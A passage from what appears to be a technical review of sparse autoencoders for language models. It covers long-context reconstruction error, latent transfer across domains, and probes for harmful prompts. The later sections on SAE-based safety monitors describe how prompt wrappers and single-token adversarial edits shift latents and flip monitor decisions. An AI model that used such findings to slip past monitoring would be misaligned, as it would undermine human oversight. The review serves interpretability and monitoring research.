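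Length may not account for the whole 12%. The baseline is the SAE's training data, which come from a different collection, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with the effect of new text. Comparing the last 1,024 tokens with the first 1,024 of the same documents would have separated the two effects. He et al. also report that the decline levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but their texts end there, so they could not have detected a later rise.

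### Does position encoding explain the difference?

Both tests used texts eight times as long as the SAEs' training sequences, so the ratio of lengths can't explain why GPT-2 did so much worse. The difference in how the two models encode position is an obvious possible cause.

Llama uses rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the residual stream. When attention compares a query vector $q$ at position $m$ with a key vector $k$ at position $n$, the model first rotates each by an angle proportional to its position. Writing $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the comparison gives

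$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

The result depends only on the distance $n - m$. The same token therefore gives the first layer the same input at positions 5 and 5,000, so the SAE there never receives a position vector it wasn't trained on. At later layers, activations can still differ with position, but only through the information that attention brings in from earlier text.

This remains a hypothesis. The researchers who studied GPT-2's layer 0 noted that SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, don't seem to have the same problem, which is informal but encouraging evidence. The GPT-2 and Llama tests also differ in model size, dictionary size and sparsity rule, and in the absolute length of the training contexts. If most of the growth in contextual information happens in the first few hundred tokens, 1,024 tokens may cover it while 128 may not. A clean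 test would be to train the same type of SAE on two small models that differ only in how they encode position, but nobody seems to have published one.

Even if the hypothesis is right, only the catastrophic failure goes away. The rise in intrinsic dimension would still make long texts harder to describe with a fixed number of latents, which is consistent with the modest increases in error and L0 on Llama.

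### Training on longer text

The direct remedy is to train on longer sequences, which takes only a little more computation at moderate lengths. Running Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token for its 8 billion weights. Attention adds, on average, about 260,000 operations per token for every token of sequence length (twice the activation size of 4,096, times 32 layers). By this estimate, lengthening sequences from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 increases the computation per activation by about 12%, while lengthening them to 128,000 roughly triples it. Longer sequences also take more memory.

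Training on longer sequences can also reduce the variety of the data. With a fixed number of training tokens, sequences that are eight times longer can mean one-eighth as many documents. He et al. shuffle activations during training because those from the same document are highly correlated, and longer sequences would make this problem worse. They would also change the type of text, since many web pages end before 8,192 tokens and the later positions would come disproportionately from books, reports and large code files.

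Developers can partly avoid this problem by running the model on long documents but keeping only a random sample of positions from each. If they keep one token in eight, the SAE's training data include late positions without losing variety. But the model still has to process the discarded tokens, so each activation takes about eight times as much compute to produce. No published work seems to compare the resulting SAE with one trained on every token of short sequences.

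It is also unclear how to choose the sequence length in advance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each SAE latent a learned coefficient for how long it persists from token to token. When the researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M with sequences of 32 to 512 tokens, the coefficients changed little. The median was 0.122 at 32 tokens and 0.151 at 512, while the 95th percentile rose by about 0.11 to 0.502. They chose 256 tokens to save compute. This is a reasonable length for estimating the coefficient, but the comparison provides little evidence about error at later positions. If the coefficient is the share of a latent's value that carries over to the next token, even a latent at 0.5 keeps only about 3% after five tokens, and sequences of 32 would be long enough to measure that.

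Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a finished SAE briefly on long text. He et al. expect that minimal fine-tuning would be enough for Llama Scope, and the GPT-2 researchers made a similar suggestion, but neither group had tried it. The GPT-2 SAE would probably need more fine-tuning, because it would have to learn to handle 896 new position vectors, whereas the Llama SAE starts from a small error. This training can also change what the existing latents respond to, so users may have to recheck the latents' labels.

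The first token causes a separate problem, which also affects short texts. Language models often give the special token at the start of a text a far larger activation than any other. If that activation vector were 50 times as long as each of the others, its squared length would be 2,500 times theirs, or about 98% of the total in a 64-token sequence. Much of an SAE's training on squared error would then go toward reconstructing a single token that carries almost no content.

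Developers handle the start token's large activation in different ways. He et al. put the start token in front of every document so that the model runs normally, but exclude its activation from the SAE's training. Gao et al. rescale every activation to length one, which stops any token from dominating but discards the information in the activations' original lengths. Excluding the token is simple, but the SAE then has no valid reconstruction for it, so anyone who splices reconstructions into the model needs to keep the original activation at that position.

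### Averaging over a turn

A faithful SAE can still produce far more output on a long transcript than anyone can read. With 128 active latents per token, a transcript of 30,000 tokens gives 3.84 million latent values. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this by describing each turn of a conversation as a unit. For a turn $T$ with $|T|$ tokens, they average the activations and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average:

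$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

About 128 latents are then active per turn, however long the turn is. Averaging tends to cancel what changes from word to word and preserve what stays constant, such as topic or tone.

Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. They compared the turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary per-token SAE and a nested version. In the nested version, all the latents together reconstruct single tokens, and half of them also learn to reconstruct the turn average. The table shows the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

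| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The per-token SAE does badly on averages even though it was trained on activations from the same conversations. An average presumably contains weak traces of far more concepts than a single token does, and 128 latents can't describe them all. The turn-averaged SAE fails even more clearly on single tokens, where it would do better if it always returned zero.

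To test how well the latents describe a turn, Der and colleagues had Claude write a structured summary of each of 2,000 held-out turns, with 24 fields such as topic, tone and intent. A judge model then compared lists of latent descriptions from different SAEs. It preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons on average. The strongest alternative took each per-token latent's maximum over the turn, and the judge preferred the turn-averaged list to it in 79.7% of comparisons. When the judge instead had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the list of maximums and 73.9% with the turn-averaged list. The turn-averaged latents give a fuller general description but leave out the details that identify a particular text.

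The first result deserves some caution because the test favours latents that track general properties. The summary fields mostly cover such properties, and the instructions for writing them discouraged quotation and paraphrase. The result also depends on how the judge is prompted. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the average preference for the turn-averaged list fell to 49.1%, which is about chance. Three other setups favoured that list, with win rates between 62.7% and 83.1%. A separate measure based on text embeddings also favoured it, by a small margin. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* is a short notice by three researchers, published among updates that Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat as preliminary.

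The main drawback for auditors is that a turn-averaged latent can indicate that a turn contains something like a jailbreak, but not which words are responsible. Averaging also dilutes short passages. If a 2,000-token message contains one suspicious sentence of 20 tokens, that sentence contributes 1% of the average, and its concepts may not be among the 128 active latents. A per-token SAE could still respond strongly to that sentence.

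Averaging over turns is more attractive for tracing causes across a conversation. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each active latent affects later latents and the model's output. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with SAEs at four layers, a per-token graph would have about 128,000 nodes and a turn-averaged one about 5,000. Der and colleagues used a turn-averaged graph on a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing to complying to producing repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense to a latent for jailbreak prompts, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token SAE had no specific latent for jailbreak prompts, and its graph led to chemical names and JSON.

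That result comes from a single conversation, with a graph assembled partly by hand. In a broader test on 300 conversations, the turn-averaged latents accounted for less of the model's computation than the per-token ones, and the nested latents accounted for the most. The nested SAE therefore seems the best of the three for attribution, though its error on single tokens is slightly higher. But its latents did poorly in the judge's comparisons of descriptions, so it doesn't combine the advantages of the per-token and turn-averaged SAEs.

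Der and colleagues also tried two documents from LongBench v2, one of 26,920 tokens and one of 30,023, treating each as a single turn. These are roughly 150 times longer than their average training example. The turn-averaged SAE found broad topics that the per-token SAE missed, such as macroeconomics in an investment report. Averages may cope with length because word-level variation cancels more completely over a longer span, but a long document may also cover more topics than 128 latents can describe. Two documents that the researchers picked from about 50 can't settle this, and the paper gives no reconstruction error for either. No one seems to have measured SAEs beyond 32,000 tokens, and the error figures stop at 8,192.

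### SAEs that use the order of tokens

Averaging discards the order of tokens within a turn. Other designs keep one description per token but use the fact that neighbouring tokens usually share a subject. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing concepts and add a loss term for them. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of these latents' values at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the main part of the term is

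$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

The loss is small when the latents at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from the other texts in the batch of $N$. Without the comparison with other texts, latents that never changed could make the loss small.

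On Gemma 2 2B, the new term barely reduced fidelity, with 75% of the variance explained against 76% for BatchTopK. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated passages into one text, the most active latents mostly changed at the boundaries between passages. Some stayed active into later passages, perhaps because the model itself keeps information about earlier text.

The standard version of the method compares only adjacent tokens, and even a variant meant to capture longer dependencies compares tokens less than 25 positions apart. That variant made it easier for a probe to tell which text a token came from, but harder to identify its part of speech. The main experiments test which concepts the latents track rather than whether reconstruction holds up past the training length.

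Lubana and colleagues go further and apply the sparsity limit only to the new information in each activation. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses its own attention step to predict part of the activation from earlier activations, and treats the rest as what the current token adds. If long contexts are hard because information accumulates, this addresses the cause, since the accumulated information no longer counts against the limit.

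Temporal Feature Analysis and SAEs trained on the same billion activations from Gemma 2 2B had similar reconstruction errors. On stories, Temporal Feature Analysis had a normalised error of 0.139, against 0.152 for BatchTopK. The two were equal on web text, and BatchTopK was slightly better on code. When the researchers added random noise to the activations, the explained variance of Temporal Feature Analysis fell more slowly than that of the SAEs, which dropped to about zero at a certain noise level.

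The drawback is that the description is harder to read. The predicted part can use any number of latents and makes up roughly three quarters or more of the reconstruction by size, so much of the activation no longer has a short list of active concepts. The attention step also uses all the earlier tokens, so the method needs more compute as the text grows. The error comparison is by type of text, not by position, so it doesn't show whether the method would avoid the rise that He and colleagues found at 8,192 tokens.

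## Whether latents keep their meaning in new domains

A low reconstruction error shows that an SAE's active latents add up to roughly the right activation, but not that each latent still tracks the concept on its label. People usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label describes its behaviour on those texts and may be wrong elsewhere.

A latent labelled in one domain can miss the same concept in another, even when reconstruction error and L0 are unchanged. Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and keeps one per token. Its encoder takes the dot product of each direction with the activation. English contracts produce the activation (5, 0), so the values are 5 and 3, and TopK keeps the first latent, which someone labels "contracts". German contracts produce (3, 4), so the values are 3 and 5, and TopK keeps the second.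 The reconstruction is exact and L0 is one in both languages, but a search of German documents with the "contracts" latent will find no contracts.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably make latents more useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 by how well their latents predict known properties of a text. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. According to a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer designs do reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

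### How probes test latents

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations or from an SAE's latents. To test transfer, researchers train a probe in one domain and score it in another. They collect texts with and without the property, run the model on them, and record the activations, often only at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then choose latents by comparing averages. If $P$ is the set of training texts with the property and $N$ the set without it, they compute for each latent $i$

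$$d_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_i(x)\,\right|$$

and keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences. A logistic regression gives each of these latents a weight, and the weights stay fixed when the probe scores texts from the new domain. The usual measure is AUC, as in the typo detection tests.

The test measures the meaning of one latent when $k = 1$, but at $k = 128$ it is closer to testing whether the SAE's description contains the property at all. A weighted sum of 128 latents can work well even if no single latent has the right label.

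The natural baseline is a probe on the raw activations. In the contracts example, a probe with weights (1, 0) would score English contracts at 5 and German ones at 3, so it would work in both languages if other texts score near 0. The probe detects a component that both kinds of contract share, which the SAE's sparsity limit obscures by keeping only the more specific latent.

Further comparisons help to locate the fault when a probe on latents fails:

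| Result in the new domain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe on raw activations works, but one on the SAE's reconstructions fails | The SAE loses relevant information |
| A probe on reconstructions works, but one on a few latents fails | The concept involves more latents, or the search chose the wrong ones |
| Latents chosen in the new domain work, but those chosen in the old domain fail | Different latents cover the concept in each domain, or the search missed a latent that works in both |
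| The probe on raw activations fails too | The training examples don't pin down the concept, or the model itself represents it differently |

### Translated text and altered names

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and ran them mainly on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. For ordinary test data, they trained several kinds of probe and selected whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the five conventional kinds slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no average benefit when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

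The study tested transfer for eight of the tasks, using 300 examples from a shifted distribution. Three test sets change the language of the text, three alter the spelling of historical figures' names or replace the figures with cartoon characters, and two are extreme versions of standard tests for grammaticality and logical entailment. Logistic regression on raw activations generally transferred better than a probe on latents from an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114.

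One possible reason is that the SAE probes had picked up latents that only happened to predict the answer in training. To check this, the researchers took the eight top latents for each of three badly affected tasks, had one language model label them, and had another rank the labels by relevance. If irrelevant latents were to blame, a probe with only the most relevant ones should transfer better. It did on two tasks, but the gains in AUC were just 0.024 and 0.052, much smaller than the drop between domains. For the third task, the paper concludes that all eight latents were necessary. (It also gives the effect of removing latents there as an increase of 0.077, which contradicts this conclusion and is presumably a slip.)

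The latents themselves were a better explanation. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. An SAE latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. One could call this a change of meaning, though the latent may have tracked an English phrase all along, with a label that was too broad because people had only seen the latent on English text.

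In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe trained on latents performed better on translated prompts than one trained on raw activations. Both probes were trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On a test set of synthetic prompts in other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64 (which turns text into strings of letters and digits), the latent-based probe had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. The gap was larger than on the same prompts before translation. The latent-based probe also correctly labelled a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message shorthand, while the raw-activation probe gave different answers for the shorthand and the full spelling.

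Several choices in this experiment favoured transfer. The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained on data that was 90% biology, so it probably had many latents specific to the subject. The researchers also took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, which gave the probe about 100 times as many active latents as the last token alone. If one latent missed a translated passage, others could still detect it. The "living room" test depended much more on a single latent.

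They also found that the text used to train the SAE and the probe should match the format of the language model's training data. If the model was trained on conversations with "Human" and "Assistant" tags, both datasets should include these tags. Adding the tags to the probe's data improved the latents' performance.

However, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The synthetic prompts contained regularities that helped classification but had nothing to do with biological weapons, and the researchers suggest that taking maximums may have caused overfitting to such data. They describe the work as preliminary.

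Kantamneni and colleagues object to one of Anthropic's baselines. Bricken and colleagues also took the maximum of each entry of the raw activation over the prompt. A latent is supposed to stand for something, so its maximum over a prompt has a natural interpretation, but a single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to weight:

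$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors. Across 60 datasets, SAE probes that took maximums over tokens beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. Adding the probe with $q$ and $v$ to the baselines lowered the rate to 8.7%. These win rates weren't measured on translated prompts, so they don't show whether the stronger baseline would have matched Anthropic's 0.96.

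Results in vision models are also mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents from the image model DINOv2 beat its raw embeddings on three of four shifted versions of ImageNet. The latents did almost nine percentage points worse than the embeddings on the fourth, which consists of artistic renditions.

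### Whether a question has an answer

An abstract concept that appears in very different situations is a more demanding test than translation, which changes a text's surface but keeps its meaning. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) chose answerability, meaning whether a model has the information to answer a question, for *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31.

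They searched for latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, and fitted a separate probe to each promising latent. They then applied these probes and a raw-activation probe to four other datasets. The table shows the results for layer 31.

| Dataset | An unanswerable example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training domain) | The passage lacks the requested fact | Best latents about 80% accurate, raw probe about 90% |
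| IDK | "Where was the arrest?" when the passage names no place | A few latents match the raw probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question that the passage doesn't settle | Latents do badly |
| Equations | A sum with an undefined variable | Several latents and the raw probe do well |
| Celebrities | The age of an invented person | A few latents do fairly well, the raw probe does badly |

According to the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the latents' transfer ranges from almost random to better than raw-activation probes. The latents succeeded on the celebrity questions, where a probe with access to the whole activation failed. This success depends on the layer, since at layer 20 nearly all the latents did badly on the same dataset, as did the raw probe.

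The SAE did have suitable latents for answerability in the failed cases. When Heindrich and colleagues searched on each dataset separately, they found a latent with more than 80% accuracy for every one. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those found using SQuAD. The SQuAD search missed them, which is a serious problem in practice because finding them required labelled examples from the new domain, and someone who already had those could train a probe on them directly.

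The researchers combined latents into groups of up to five, at each step pairing the 50 best smaller groups with the 500 best single latents. Larger groups were more accurate on SQuAD, but on other datasets they were no better than the best single latent, and sometimes worse. Perhaps the extra latents captured patterns specific to SQuAD.

Probes trained on raw activations were unreliable too. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten of them on different samples of SQuAD. The probes had very similar weights and all did well on SQuAD, but their accuracy in other domains varied widely.

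A small difference in weights can cause this. Suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones, and the second entry stays near 0 throughout SQuAD. Probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and give almost the same scores on SQuAD. If the second entry is 20 throughout a new domain, the first probe's scores are 3 and 1, so with a threshold of 0 it classifies every question as answerable. The second probe's scores are −1 and −3, so it classifies every question as unanswerable. Both probes are 50% accurate, although each still scores every answerable question above every unanswerable one and so has an AUC of 1.

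Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy, so their results don't distinguish a threshold that no longer fits from a probe that no longer tracks the concept. A few labelled examples from the new domain could fix only the threshold.

The main figures use each latent's value before the activation function sets small values to zero. At that stage, a latent is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the test compares directions from the SAE with a direction from labelled data. In the contracts example, the "contracts" latent has a value of 3 on German text before TopK and 0 after it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the final values, they found fewer relevant latents because many were inactive, but some still transferred well.

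The training domain also mattered, as probes and latents from BoolQ could transfer much worse than those from SQuAD. The unanswerable BoolQ examples were made by pairing questions with passages from similar examples, which captures only one way for a question to be unanswerable. No search method can recover the general concept of unanswerability from data in which a narrower concept predicts the labels equally well.

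### Harmful requests in new disguises

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published informal results on a task closer to actual monitoring. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful whether the model refused it or a jailbreak worked.

The training domain combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts and made some harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The test domain used other datasets, other jailbreaks and other ways of making prompts harmless. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 test-domain examples.

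The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 in the new domain. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with more latents (somewhere between 5 and 20 was enough) became nearly perfect in the training domain but still did worse in the new one. The team had expected SAE latents to do well in the new domain, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to use accidental differences between datasets than a probe with thousands of weights.

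The baseline was near-perfect, so the SAE could at best tie with it. The result does show that the activations contained the relevant information and that a direction learned with a simple probe could transfer. The training examples were therefore good enough, unlike those in some of the answerability tests.

To find out whether the SAE had lost the information, Smith and colleagues trained probes on its reconstructions and measured how much lower they scored than probes on raw activations:

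| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on test data from the same domain | Loss in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

In the training domain, the reconstructions kept almost everything that a probe needed. For the original SAE, the loss was more than 20 times larger in the new domain, which a test on data from the training domain would have missed. The probes could use the full reconstruction, so a bad choice of latents cannot explain the loss, and at least this part of the failure comes from the SAE.

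The original SAEs were at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on the chat model's activations for pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any answers from the model. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chats from scratch and also trained existing ones further on chats. Both methods improved the probes by similar amounts, and the further training closed about half the gap between single latents and the raw-activation probe. Reinitialising some latents before the further training, or adding the probe's own prompts to it, made no clear difference. The team recommends further training as the default because it is easier.

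The remaining half of the gap is harder to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The SAE may also lack some directions, or represent accidental patterns as well as it represents meaningful ones, so that using only a few latents would not keep the accidental patterns out. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. In hindsight, they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat raw-activation probes in a new domain.

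The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this project and negative results from other groups. It did not call SAEs useless, and said the probing results alone would not have been enough for the decision.

### The same request in a different setting

The probing studies mostly change the whole text, whereas a narrower test leaves a sentence intact and changes what surrounds it. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Mei and Ma ran this test on 27 public SAEs for eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,000 short English prompts and always compared latents at the same token of the original sentence.

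One variant of the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater" puts an unrelated remark about an office window before it. Others add a competing instruction, a request to restate the text, or the label "Prompt:". Two other kinds edit the sentence itself, by adding punctuation or replacing a word such as the name. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both the original and the variant, divided by the number active in at least one of them.

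| Change | Overlap | Newly active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | 0.38 | 46% |
| Competing instruction | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction about the request | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format label | 0.38 | 50% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 20% |
| Word replacement | 0.78 | 13% |

If 50 latents are active before a change and 50 after it, an overlap of 0.39 means that only 28 are active both times. Replacing Maya with Olivia, which changes the meaning of the sentence, therefore disturbs the latents much less than a remark about a window does.

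The change in the latents may accurately reflect a change in the model, since an irrelevant remark also changes the activations. When Mei and Ma blocked Pythia-70M's attention to the added text, the latents' response fell to between 5% and 10% of its original size, so most of the change there came from the model reading that text. The overlap figures cannot show how much the SAEs added to the change, because there is no matching measure of how much the raw activations changed.

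The changes follow a regular pattern. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents per case that changed strongly and usually in the same direction across several variants of one kind. On new variants, these latents moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, against 75.8% for random latents from the same pool of candidates. When the researchers left one template out of the selection, the selected latents still moved in the expected direction 89.4% of the time on that template. In all 27 SAEs, context and wrappers had a stronger effect than local edits. Someone who knows that a monitor will receive prompts in a certain wrapper could therefore measure in advance which latents the wrapper affects.

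A probe's decisions can be much more stable than the list of active latents. Heindrich and colleagues reworded the instruction around the SQuAD questions in five ways and found that this had little effect on either the latents or the raw-activation probes. Mei and Ma trained safety probes on latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,800 harmful and harmless prompts in total. When the prompts changed, the AUC stayed above 0.90, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions flipped.

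Because these probes are linear, the effect of a change splits exactly into contributions from individual latents. If $w_i$ is the weight of latent $i$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after the change, the score moves by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big)$$

where the latent values are on the scale that the probe uses. A large weight has no effect if the latent doesn't change, and a large change has no effect if the weight is zero. Resetting the selected latents to their original values reversed about 72% of the errors on altered prompts, even though the probes used 415 and 862 latents. This changes only the probe's input, so it helps to explain an error but isn't a usable fix for a monitor that never sees the original prompt.

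For Gemma, both harmful and harmless prompts scored higher with context or wrappers than with local edits. This is partly the same threshold problem as in the answerability example, because the ranking of prompts by score degrades less than the decisions made with a fixed threshold. A monitor that uses a fixed threshold would need to be recalibrated for each common format.

### Changing a single token

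Deliberate attacks can change which latents are active with much smaller edits. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find the most damaging one-token replacement or addition to a short text. Depending on the attack, the goal was to make the active latents as different as possible from the original ones, make them resemble those of an unrelated text, or switch a particular latent on or off.

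The attacks worked in most settings on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and had little effect on the models' own activations. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the strongest latents of two unrelated texts. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE latents may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight without further processing to stabilise them.

Some of this fragility is unavoidable, because under a sparsity limit a tiny change in the activation can replace one active latent with another of nearly equal value, as can also happen over a long document. Counting which latents are active gives these swaps the same weight as the loss of a strong latent. The evaluation also assumes that small edits change the meaning only slightly, which is usually reasonable but fails when an edit adds or removes a word like "not". The results are worst cases found by a search, so they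 give little evidence of how often ordinary unfamiliar text causes the same problem, but worst cases are what matter for a monitor that people are trying to evade.

### Latents as a source of hypotheses

All these probing tests start with a known concept and labelled examples, but many users have neither. They look at which latents are active on some puzzling text, read those latents' labels, and form a hypothesis to check in another way. A latent that misses half of all cases would be a bad classifier, but it could still draw attention to something nobody had thought of, and a false alarm takes up only some reading time.

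Some studies found latents useful for spotting flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment, and doing so presumably also helped the raw-activation probe. In Anthropic's data, a latent for academic formatting instructions predicted harmlessness. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong.

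Simpler methods could often reveal the same things as latents. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that, in one dataset, AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. But that probe needed a labelled dataset. These comparisons don't cover cases where an investigator has unlabelled text and doesn't know what to look for.

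A latent can also score highly on a probing test and still have a poor label. One latent detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". This does not affect classification, because the probe never uses the label, but the label would mislead an investigator who relied on it.

A more relevant test for discovery would score the labels on text from the new domain. In the usual method, a language model uses a latent's label to predict how active the latent will be on new passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Smith and colleagues weight these scores by how often each latent is active, because a misleading latent that appears constantly does more damage than one that almost never appears. On chat data, this gives more weight to the latents that are active most often in chats.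 They also found that the scores depend heavily on the dataset, so a score from web text can't replace one from chats.

Even when a latent's label is accurate, investigators can miss text where it fails to activate. They can check an activation by reading the text, but they have no reason to check text where the latent is inactive. Someone who searched French documents with the "living room" latent would get no results and might reasonably conclude that none of them mentioned a living room.

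## Choosing the training text

If a sparse autoencoder learns latents that fit only its training text, the obvious remedy is to train it on text that resembles the inputs it will later receive. Developers mostly choose among three sources of training text.

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web text like the model's pretraining data | A wide range of subjects and styles, often including books and code | Chat formatting, refusals and the model's own answers |
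| Logs of conversations | Real requests, including harmful ones and jailbreak attempts | Long documents and much specialist text; the answers often come from other models |
| Text that the model generates | The model's own phrasing, even if its pretraining data are secret | Whatever the model rarely writes unprompted, such as hostile prompts |

Developers can choose the text independently of the model. For example, they can run a chat model on web pages, or a base model on conversations, and train an SAE on the resulting activations. Changing the text matters more than changing the model, at least for the one concept that researchers have examined closely.

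### From a base model to its chat version

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, kept the text fixed and changed the model. They trained one SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and one on its chat version, using text from the Pile for both, and applied each SAE to both models.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Delta loss | FVU |
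|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 0.12 | 0.319 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 0.10 | 0.391 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 0.308 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 0.28 | 0.474 |

The SAE trained on the base model raises the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the SAE trained on the chat model itself. Kissane and colleagues conclude that SAEs transfer surprisingly well. However, the base SAE uses about a quarter more latents on the chat model and still leaves about a quarter more variance unexplained. Transferring the chat SAE to the base model works less well, with a larger increase in loss and more unexplained variance.

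For the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B, delta loss and FVU ranked the base and chat SAEs in opposite order. The base SAE left 41% of the chat model's variance unexplained, against 24% for the chat SAE, but it raised the prediction loss by less (0.24 against 0.43). Judged by delta loss alone, the base SAE would appear to fit the chat model better than the chat SAE does.

These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1% of the text. In Mistral, they are mostly the start token and newlines. Including them raises the base SAE's average squared error on the chat model from about 1,300 to about 724,000. To reduce this error, Kissane and colleagues trained the base SAE further on 5 million of the chat model's activations, less than 1% of the 800 million tokens used in the original training. The error fell to 1,189, close to the 1,054 of the SAE trained from scratch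 on the chat model, and L0 fell to 86.

The title includes "usually" because transfer failed on Gemma 1 2B. On the chat version, the SAE trained on the base model raised the prediction loss by 6.99, compared with 0.06 for the SAE trained on the chat model. The base SAE's squared error was about 16 times that of always predicting the mean. The weights of the two Gemma versions differ much more than those of other base and chat pairs, which probably explains the failure. Comparing the weights is therefore a quick first check before reusing an SAE.

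Chat models mostly process conversations, so Kissane and colleagues also had the Mistral chat model answer about 50 instructions and applied both SAEs to the answers. The chat SAE's FVU rose from 0.308 on the Pile to 0.456 on the answers, where the base SAE's FVU was 0.503. Changing the text therefore seems to have raised FVU about three times as much as changing the model the SAE was trained on, although some of the rise between texts could come from a difference in how widely the activations spread.

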